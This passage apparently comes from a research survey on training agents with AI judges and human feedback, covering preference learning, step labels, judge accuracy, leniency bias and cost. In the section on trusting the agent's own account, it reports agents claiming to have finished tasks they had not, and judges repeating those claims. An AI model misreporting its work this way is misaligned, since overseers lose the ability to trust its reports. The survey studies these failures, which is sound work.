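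It therefore matters whether the verdicts are right. Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same steps independently in 200 trajectories from the start of training and 200 from after 50 training steps:

| | Start | After 50 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all steps | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Faulty steps that the agent flagged | 74.1% | 89.2% |
| Flagged steps that were faulty | 80.3% | 80.9% |

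The agent became a better judge although its judgments earned no reward. But the last row of the table hardly changed, so about one penalty in five still fell on a step that GPT-5.5 considered acceptable. The figures imply that the share of faulty steps fell from about 62% to 31%, which left more good steps for the agent to flag by mistake. Because GPT-5.5 is also a model, the table measures agreement between two models, not accuracy against human verdicts. In a separate audit of 400 trajectories, GPT-5.5 found no confirmed case of an agent only pretending to follow its strategy.

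### How far laboratories rely on AI feedback

AI feedback is now a standard part of training, but outsiders can't easily determine its exact share. Lambert reports that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models and that NVIDIA has trained several models on a mixture of human comparisons and feedback from language models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 judges its own answers in pairs against a limited set of rubrics, according to *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. Lambert also reports that a judge with a list of common bugs decides where to insert the hints in Composer 2.5's training.

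Academic studies often find that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, but Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a major competitive advantage. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects large operations to add human feedback eventually. It is unclear why human data still helps these laboratories. One hypothesis is that it gives finer control over how a model behaves in a product, but Lambert knows of no study that has tested this.

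### Whose preferences the agent learns

The strongest argument for judges is their generality. Unlike the odd-one-out simulator or τ-bench's database check, a judge needs only an instruction in ordinary language. The same model can assess a summary, a shopping trip and a conversation with an upset customer. It can also weigh politeness against brevity, or speed against caution, which nobody has a formula for. Because a judge is cheap to run, it can assess every attempt the current policy makes, as the simulator did.

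The main objection is that training passes the judge's biases on to the policy. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If annotators choose the better of two answers 70% of the time and their mistakes are random, a reward model can still learn from enough comparisons what makes an answer better. But if a judge always chooses the longer answer, its labels are perfectly consistent and the reward model learns to reward length, an error that more labels from the same judge would only reinforce.

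Researchers have found that models used as judges tend to favour their own answers over those of other models. This is a particular concern when an agent judges itself. The bias could also persist across generations of models if developers use each generation to judge the next, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) considers natural. A policy can absorb a judge's preferences without deliberately exploiting its weaknesses, though it may learn to do that too.

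Written principles and rubrics reduce the problem by letting people read and dispute part of the standard. They can't remove the problem, because the judge still determines what counts as "harmful" or "well organised" in each case. Lee and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning might amplify a judge's biases as well as copy them. They recommended treating the preferences of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

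## The case for human annotation

Lee and colleagues recommended expert preferences as the standard in medicine, law and employment, but the argument for human feedback applies more widely. People know what they want from an agent, while an automatic check covers only what someone wrote down. A person watching the agent can object to something nobody listed, such as the 30-minute connection in the flight-booking example. Experts can also assess and explain work when no program has the answer.

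Very capable models can still misread what people want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants it to do.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for tasks like scrambling an egg, where people recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it. Demonstrations don't always solve the problem, because few people could control every joint of a robot with a body nothing like theirs.

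Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. They picked the better clip, marked the two as equal or declined to compare them. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's scores, and the contractors went on to compare clips of the agent's newer behaviour.

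A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into P, the probability that a person prefers the first clip. But people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

If the reward model gives clip A a 99.9% probability of being better and a contractor accidentally picks B, the loss without the correction is 6.9, and training moves the two scores sharply towards each other. The correction lowers the loss to 3.0 and makes this effect more than 50 times weaker, so a single mistake does little harm.

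To measure how much human error hurt the agents' performance, the researchers trained other agents on the choices of a synthetic oracle, a program that always picked the clip with more of the task's true reward. They also trained agents directly on the true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as 3,300 from the oracle. Christiano and colleagues suggest that more human comparisons were needed because contractors made mistakes, applied different standards, and worked at uneven rates, which left some stages of training with too few labels.

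On two tasks, however, human labels worked better than those of an oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. One task involved a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and it learned more from their choices than from the oracle's. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the simple formula for that bonus was less useful.

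The other was Enduro, a racing game in which the agent has to overtake other cars. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained on the score with the same algorithm. A different algorithm did about as well using the score alone, so the contractors' labels made up for poor exploration rather than adding information missing from the score.

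With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers think short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate. They also removed the penalty for large joint forces from the standard robotics tasks, because people can't judge forces they can't see in a video.

Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three to five runs, so some of the differences on individual tasks may be due to chance. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of a contractor.

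The method was meant to teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), added expert demonstrations. Without access to the games' scores, its agents outperformed agents trained by imitation alone in seven of nine games and exceeded human performance in two.

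### When labels go out of date

Annotators compare clips of an agent's behaviour from one point in training, and that behaviour changes as training continues. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all the labels at the beginning. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent trained with the resulting reward model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. It then played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

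The reward model captured only part of the true reward, presumably because clips from an untrained agent show many lost points and few winning shots. The labels in this experiment came from the oracle, so human error played no part, but even accurate feedback can become outdated as the agent's play changes.

The remedy was to keep collecting comparison labels during training, at a rate that roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled. This gave the reward model a good start and still let it adapt to new behaviour. But it requires people to keep pace with the training program. Progress on one robotics task was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. A judge model that scores every new answer, as in Lee and colleagues' direct variant, avoids this problem.

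Staleness matters less when an agent uses annotations to learn what words mean rather than which behaviour is better. For *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) collected all their annotations before training, based on recordings of human players. An instruction like "jump over the skull" still refers to the same actions after the agent has improved.

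### Descriptions as extra reward

Goyal and colleagues used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, collects keys and avoids enemies. They cut 20 recordings into 2,708 clips of three seconds each and paid three crowdworkers per clip to write an instruction that would produce the behaviour shown. Each worker received six clips.

Some workers wrote comments such as "Good game!" instead of describing the clips. The researchers read each worker's six answers and discarded all six if any was generic, or if they were so similar that the worker had probably ignored the clips. This left 6,870 descriptions, about 15% fewer than three per clip would give. The researchers did not correct the spelling or check whether the remaining descriptions matched their clips.

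They used the descriptions to train a network called LEARN, which estimates whether an instruction matches a stretch of play. LEARN receives the instruction and the share of time the player spent on each action, such as jumping or moving left, but not the screen. The researchers created matching examples by pairing a description with actions from its own clip, and mismatched examples by substituting another clip's description or random action shares.

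During reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and an extra reward at each step for following the instruction:

R = γ · φ(now) − φ(before), where φ = P(match) − P(mismatch)

Suppose the discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, is 0.99, and the agent's recent jumps to the left raise φ from 0.2 to 0.5. The agent earns 0.295. If it then wanders off and φ falls back to 0.2, it loses 0.302, so it can't gain reward by alternating between the two. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that was best under the original reward is still best when they add this one. A bad description can therefore slow the agent down but doesn't change the best way to play.

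The researchers tested LEARN on 15 tasks, using three new human descriptions of each. After 500,000 steps, agents with the extra reward had completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents without it, an increase of 69% (the paper reports 60%). The extra reward significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks, slowed it on one and made no clear difference on three.

Noisy descriptions from untrained workers were therefore good enough to guide exploration, though the setting made this easier. LEARN relies on action counts, so it cannot distinguish a jump over a skull from a jump anywhere else, or "climb the ladder, then jump" from the reverse order. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these counts were enough because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction.

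### Marking each step of a solution

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison between human and automatic labels. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, so its training data must mark each step as right or wrong. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues recruited people to label steps, using detailed instructions and careful procedures, and released the labels as PRM800K. The cost led other researchers to look for an automatic substitute.

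The usual substitute for human labels is Monte Carlo estimation. A model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times, say eight. If at least one attempt reaches the known answer, the step counts as correct. This method can mislabel both wrong and correct steps. If a solution states that 7 × 8 = 54, a model that continues from there may notice the slip and repair it, so the wrong step counts as correct. On a hard problem, all eight attempts may fail after a sound step, which then counts as wrong. At eight attempts per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions. *SCAN* (2025) identifies the amount of computation and the noise in the labels as the method's two main problems.

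Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source and tested each resulting version in two ways. In the first test, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. In the second, the model chose the best of eight solutions and was scored only on whether its choice had the correct final answer.

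| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the wrong step | Choosing a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Training on human labels gave the best results at locating errors, with less than a third as many examples. The advantage was largest on hard problems. On the most difficult set, the model trained on human labels scored 44.3, compared with 19.8 for the model trained on Monte Carlo labels, even though the annotators had worked only on problems from an easier benchmark. However, PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, contains different solutions from the other two datasets, so some of the difference may come from the solutions rather than from who labelled them.

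The order is reversed in the last column because models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A reward model that detects the fault gives the solution a low score, which counts against the reward model when only the final answer is graded. On such solutions, the model trained on PRM800K detected the error 38.2% of the time on average, while one trained on a public set of Monte Carlo labels detected it 3.8% of the time. None of the three models in the table chose the right answer as often as a majority vote among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time.

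The researchers next kept only the solutions on which Monte Carlo estimation and a judge model agreed about where the error was. A model of the same size, trained on a larger collection filtered this way, outperformed the model trained on human labels at both tasks, scoring 73.5 at finding wrong steps and 67.6% at choosing answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 at finding wrong steps when the researchers simply prompted it to check the solutions.

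In mathematics, developers can now get good step labels without paying people to write them. But Monte Carlo estimation requires a known final answer, and the researchers started from about 500,000 problems that had one. For a task without known final answers, either a judge model alone or people would have to check the steps.

### Judging research before anyone knows the result

No program can check whether a proposal for AI safety research is good, because the proposal may concern risks from systems that don't yet exist. The quickest way to find out is to ask experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI models agree with such researchers.

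Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions like those behind earlier research projects. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This produced 92 pairs, and the task was to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

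The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77% from the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

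The original test had only 92 pairs, so the uncertainty for each model was about ten percentage points either way, which makes it hard to tell which models are better. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time to think. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web.

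The models may also have judged something slightly different from what they were asked to judge. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. On 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 chose correctly 69% of the time.

More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. If safety researchers share a mistaken preference, a model that disagrees with them loses points for being correct. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison has a related limitation, since a good idea that no researcher pursued would count as a miss.

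Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and development. Each designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and was scored on the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the expert baseline, set by the best expert attempt at each problem, with less than half the compute and at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals, but the contrast suggests that human judgment adds most where results are unavailable or would take years to arrive.

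### When annotators disagree

In TASTE, estimated agreement between the expert researchers was only 53% before their discussions. Counting only strongly confident scores from after the discussions raised it to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap helped raise it further. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others had more mundane causes that a conversation can easily fix, such as a researcher misreading the proposal the first time.

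Discussion and filtering improve labels, but several scarce experts have to read and discuss the same text, and filtering then discards much of what they produce. The remaining pairs are the clearest ones, so a reward model trained on them would learn what experts agree on but not how to weigh close calls.

Disagreement between annotators does less harm when mistakes are random and labels are cheap. Christiano and colleagues could allow for careless answers in their formula because they had thousands of comparisons for each game. Annotators who compare clips for hours will also get tired, but the work can be divided among many people, as it was for the crowdworkers who each described six Atari clips. Neither measure helps if all the annotators lack the same knowledge or if the agent learns to mislead them.

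### Choosing what people should label

Supporters of human annotation respond to these objections by arguing that people need not label everything, because a model can handle the routine cases and send the rest to human annotators. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) treats the choice of which trajectories to ask people about as a key part of learning from preferences.

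Suppose a model labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 2,000 wrong, and people have time to check 1,000. If they check at random, they will find about 200 mistakes. If they check the 1,000 on which the model was least sure, and it was practically guessing on those, they will find about 500. Each human label is then two and a half times as effective at finding mistakes, but about 1,500 mistakes remain among the labels the model was more sure of.

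RLTHF saved most of the human work by sending people only the hard cases, but Christiano and colleagues had less success with an earlier form of selection. They trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, had the models predict the preferred clip in ten times as many pairs as people would label, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers call disagreement a crude measure of how much a model would learn from a label, and would have preferred to estimate the value of the information directly.

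Selecting cases for human annotation works best when the cases that confuse a model are easy for people. A vision-language model may be unsure whether a plastic apple is food or a toy, while the apple's owner could settle it. But if a comparison is difficult because the clip is ambiguous or the proposals are equally good, the human label will be unreliable too. TASTE's researchers agreed more when they kept only confident judgments, but a routing system would probably not send them those cases.

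Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' filter could be another way to choose cases for human annotation. In one experiment, Monte Carlo estimation and the judge model disagreed about where the error was in roughly 60% of solutions. The researchers discarded all of these, but a project with some money for annotators could have paid them to resolve a sample of the disagreements.

People can also divide the work by task instead of by case. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes giving AI the safety research tasks whose results anyone can measure. Human researchers would then have more time to decide which measures are worth improving, model possible threats and interpret surprising results.

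Sending people only the labels a judge is unsure of misses the errors it makes confidently. For example, a judge that always prefers longer answers can be confident every time, and two models with the same bias will agree with each other. To catch such errors, people have to check a random sample of the confident labels as well as the doubtful ones.

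## Whether automatic verdicts are accurate enough, and what they cost

Several groups have had people read whole trajectories of agents operating websites and desktop software and judge whether each attempt succeeded. These labels show how often automatic verdicts are wrong, and whether they more often accept failed attempts or reject successful ones.

### False acceptances and false rejections

A verdict can be wrong because it accepts a failed attempt or because it rejects a successful one. Precision, which also mattered for relabelled instructions, falls with false acceptances, and recall falls with false rejections:

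precision = successes accepted / all attempts accepted

recall = successes accepted / all successes

A judge that accepts everything has perfect recall, but its precision is only the agent's own success rate.

Developers often train the agent to imitate only the attempts that the judge accepted. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision because a false acceptance gives the agent a failed attempt to copy, while a false rejection only leaves out a good example.

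Reinforcement learning also learns from rejected attempts, but false acceptances seem to be more harmful than false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic checks. In one experiment on code generation, a model trained with reliable rewards scored 20.8. It scored 16.0 when most of the errors in the rewards were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, although the errors weakened the signal equally in both cases. False rejections are harmful too. In another study, correcting the ones made by a rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

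### Rules and judges on web tasks

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four language-model agents at 351 web tasks, which ranged from online shopping to business software. They compared automatic verdicts with experts' verdicts on 1,106 of the attempts, about 295 of which the experts judged successful. The table compares the official rules for each task with GPT-4o, the most precise of 12 judges, which read the agent's reasoning and actions and a text outline of the final page. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

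| | Rule-based checks | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| Attempts accepted | 197 | 351 |
| Successes among them | 165 | 245 |
| Failures among them | 32 | 106 |
| Share of failures | 16% | 30% |

If an agent were trained on the judge's selection, three in ten of the examples it learned to copy would therefore be failures. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it was about 86% for one method and 85% for the other. Replacing the rules with the judge would add 80 successes to the training set, but also 74 failures.

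The share of accepted attempts that are failures also depends on how often the agent succeeds. These agents succeeded 27% of the time. If the agent succeeded only 10% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 59% of the accepted attempts would be failures. At a success rate of 60%, the share would be 10%. An automatic filter is therefore least reliable for weak agents and hard tasks, where good examples are already scarce.

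The rules had low recall because they often required one exact outcome. When a user asked which national park was closest to the largest city in Maine, an agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the name by itself. Gupta and Joshi report the same tendency in mathematics, where rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7–14% of correct ones. On general science questions, the checkers reject 42–65% of correct answers.

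These errors can also distort comparisons between agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites, an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than one based on GPT-4o when judged by the rules (29.5% against 25.6%), but a lower one when judged by the experts (33.3% against 42.3%). Fixed rules work well, however, when a task has one definite end state. On 18 basic tasks in business software, they accepted 92% of successes and no failures.

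The judges in this test were models in use in early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later models are considerably better at recognising success. The study also shows that a judge can be good at one question and poor at another. GPT-4o identified 97% of the attempts in which the agent got stuck repeating itself, and 80% of its warnings about repetition were correct. It also flagged 92% of the attempts with potentially harmful side effects, but only 8% of those warnings were correct.

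### The leniency of newer judges

A broader test, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), compared 27 judges on 1,019 attempts at tasks on the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu Linux. Agents from four model families made the attempts, and 43% succeeded. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7%. It accepted 91.1% of the successes and rejected 88.9% of the failures, so about 14% of the attempts it accepted were failures. When GPT-4o judged the same attempts, 30% of those it accepted were failures, as in the earlier study. Newer models have therefore cut the share of failures in a filtered training set by about half.

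The improvement is much smaller on hard cases. Sun and colleagues built a harder set of 284 attempts, mostly ones on which human annotators had first disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 was again the best judge, at 69.7% accuracy, but only 30% of these attempts were successes, so a program that rejected every attempt would score the same. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 60 successes and 60 failures, so about half of a training set filtered this way would be failures. The judges' average accuracy was 52%.

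Across all judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one, and even among the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. Two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of a task that the agent had not finished. Sun and colleagues call this tendency a leniency bias. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successes but caught only 46.3% of failures, and only 1.5% of those in the hard set.

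A few judges were too strict instead. GPT-5.2 caught 92.2% of failures but accepted only 73.0% of successes. About 12% of the attempts it accepted were failures, a slightly smaller share than for Claude Opus 4.8. But a developer who relied on its verdicts would lose more than a quarter of the good examples.

### Trusting the agent's own account

Many of the failed attempts that fooled judges ended with the agent claiming success. In one, the task required running `git status`. The command never appeared on the screen, but the agent's account persuaded judges. Lù and colleagues had seen similar errors. An agent told to buy a box of cereal only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

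Sun and colleagues removed parts of the judges' input to measure how much judges rely on the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Without that text, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which of the final screenshots the judges received changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative far more than on the screen, which explains why a confident closing claim can mislead them.

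However, the text can't be left out, because it also contains useful evidence. On a web page, the words an agent typed may no longer be visible in the last screenshots. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the actions still lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The experiment shows only that judges depend on the text. The evidence linking this dependence to false acceptances comes mainly from individual cases like those above.

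Judges appear to accept failed attempts more often when the attempts are long. On OSWorld, an established set of desktop tasks with their own checking programs, 88% of the judges' disagreements with those programs were apparent false acceptances. The rate of apparent false acceptance rose from 20% to 37% for attempts longer than 16 steps. Some of these may be errors by the checking programs, which also reject valid solutions. But the five final screenshots often don't show whether every requirement of a long task was met, and giving judges up to 16 screenshots brought no consistent improvement.

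### Why votes and longer reasoning barely help

A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, and it cost several times as much. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time, but these judges tended to misjudge the same attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from other tasks, in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

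At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the attempts, but a vote couldn't identify which judge to trust. Sun and colleagues suggest giving confident verdicts more weight, though they did not test this.

Longer reasoning helped weak judges more than strong ones. It raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 2.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4. GPT-5.5 improved from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. If judges err mainly because they accept the agent's account, more reasoning about the same account may not correct the error. Sun and colleagues think an explicit instruction to verify completion might help more, but they didn't test this either. Their standard prompt already included a warning that the action history might contain false claims of success.

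The researchers also found that 6–9% of the same judge's verdicts changed when they reran it with some randomness in its output, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. Such changes have little effect on an agent's measured average success rate, but they matter more in training, where each verdict determines the reward for a particular attempt.

### How often people agree

These accuracy figures depend on the human labels being right. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator review one agent's attempts on WebArena, and the two annotators agreed on whether an attempt succeeded 89.3% of the time. For OSReward, three annotators independently reviewed each attempt. All three agreed on 75% of attempts, which means that two annotators agreed 83% of the time on average.

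If the annotators made mistakes independently, this level of agreement implies that each was right about 91% of the time. The best judge, at 89.7%, was therefore about as accurate as one person reading the attempt once. The final human labels should be more accurate than the judge or a single annotator, because two senior reviewers discussed every attempt on which the annotators disagreed and discarded those with unresolved quality problems.

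When senior reviewers rechecked 373 difficult attempts while assembling the hard set, they found that this process had mislabeled 18 of them, or about 5%. A judge may occasionally have lost points for disagreeing with a mistaken human verdict, but errors at this rate are far too few to explain the sharp drop on the hard set.

### What a verdict costs

The human review for OSReward took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 attempts in the final set. Sun and colleagues give the cost of judging the same set with Claude Opus 4.8 as $86 in one place and about $100 in another, which comes to 8 to 10 cents per attempt. At these rates, a million verdicts would cost:

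| Source of verdicts | One attempt | A million attempts | Accuracy on the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 47 minutes | 785,000 hours | Used as the standard |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8–10 cents | $84,000–$98,000 | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 cents | $45,000 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 cents | $2,000 | 57.0% |

At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a human verdict that takes 47 minutes costs nearly $16, so a million of them would cost about $16 million.

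This comparison is somewhat unfair to people because the 47 minutes cover three annotators, the reviewers' discussions, a second look at difficult cases and time spent on attempts that the reviewers discarded. A single reading took at most 14 minutes on average, or less than $5 at the same wage. That is still about 50 times the price of Claude Opus 4.8 for a verdict of similar accuracy.

The estimate also leaves out much of the human work. The annotators had to learn the applications before they started, and people wrote about 1,500 candidate tasks, of which about 800 passed review. The estimate for the judge leaves out the human labels needed to measure its accuracy. Neither figure includes the cost of running the agents or the harm done by wrong verdicts.

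Reinforcement learning requires many verdicts. Sun and colleagues describe a modest run of 200 updates, each using 16 tasks with 16 attempts per task, which requires 51,200 verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 could supply them for about $4,000. A human panel would need 40,000 hours, or 20 years of work by one person. Sun and colleagues consider the best automatic judges too expensive for academic groups that need many such runs. For a large company, the judges' errors are probably a greater obstacle than their price.

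### Training a cheaper judge on agreement

Sun and colleagues trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, to lower the price. They could not afford human labels for tens of thousands of attempts, so they collected about 322,000 verdicts from strong judges. Because training data, unlike a test, can leave out difficult cases, they kept an attempt only if its verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the attempts passed.

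This produced 96,600 training examples from 70,000 attempts, each containing a judge's verdict and written reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to produce both. They then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 attempts, mostly false successes that the model first judged wrongly but sometimes judged correctly when it tried again. The model received a reward of 1 for matching the agreed verdict and 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the correct format.

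| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all attempts | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Successes accepted | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Failures caught | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy, hard set | 39.4% | 60.2% |
| Failures caught, hard set | 14.1% | 57.6% |

The share of failures among the attempts that the model accepted fell from about 35% to 18%. But the model also rejected more successes than before, and the researchers found that the reinforcement learning stage mainly shifted its errors from false acceptances towards false rejections. Judging the full set cost $1.36, or about $1,300 for a million attempts. A version with 35 billion parameters was only slightly better on the hard set and no better overall.

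This filter can't remove errors that the strong judges share. But training on agreement did reduce leniency when measured against the independent human labels in OSReward. OS-Shepherd also caught more failures than general-purpose Qwen judges on OSWorld and on AndroidWorld, a set of mobile tasks, neither of which had supplied training examples. On the hard set, however, it still accepted more than 40% of failures. These tests measure the quality of the verdicts, which may not predict how well an agent would learn from them.

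### Verdicts on individual steps

In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), human annotators labeled individual steps in 305 long computer tasks, which were divided into 2,814 subgoals. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours, or over 16 hours per task.

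A reviewer labelled each task independently before seeing the annotator's answers. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 95% of steps but would agree on 75% by chance, κ is 0.80. Annotators and reviewers reached a κ of 0.987 on the subgoal, 0.940 on completion, 0.869 on progress and 0.847 on feasibility. Agreement was high on all four questions, although progress and feasibility seem to leave more room for interpretation.

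The researchers then compared judges with the human labels. Their score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight even if one answer is rare. The best judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting:

| Question about the step | Human score | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
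| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising completed subgoals, which is encouraging given how often judges accepted unfinished tasks in OSReward. Specific subgoals may be easier to judge than a whole task, though the two studies used different judges and tasks. The judge was much worse at recognising progress, which a reward for individual steps would often depend on. Wang and colleagues point out that some cases are debatable, such as a step that adds a useful function to a program but also introduces a bug. Even so, people agreed with each other much more often than with the judge.

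Here, longer reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on completion from 67.8 without reasoning to 94.3 at the highest setting, a far larger gain than any in OSReward. But it also made the judge less likely to rate the subgoal infeasible. The judge did so in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning, compared with 15.3% for people.

At the highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 82 cents per task. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 5 cents and matched people's verdicts on 91.2% of subgoals, compared with 94.1% for Sol. Luna scored only 52.8 on progress, however, so it was adequate for counting finished subgoals but poor at rewarding steps.

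### Random errors and systematic errors

As with preference labels, random errors in verdicts do less harm than a consistent bias. If the errors are random, what matters for GRPO is how much more often the judge accepts a success than a failure. Gupta and Joshi express this as

J = share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the outcome. The average learning signal shrinks in proportion to J, at least in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the web study, J was about 0.70 for GPT-4o (0.83 − 0.13) and 0.52 for the rules (0.56 − 0.04). By this measure, GPT-4o is the better source of reward, even though the rules work better as a filter.

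In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while training a model on mathematics, which gives a J of 0.2. The model's score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Robots also improved after training on descriptions that were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 has a J of 0.80 on all of OSReward and 0.40 on the hard set, so an agent should be able to learn a great deal from its verdicts if its errors are random. Qwen3-VL-30B has a J of 0.46 overall but only 0.003 on the hard set, where an agent would learn almost nothing from its verdicts.

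This tolerance varies. Another model in the same experiments collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. In a separate study, reversing the reward on 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a programming study that used language models to check answers, training stalled at a reward of 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter checker but reached 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

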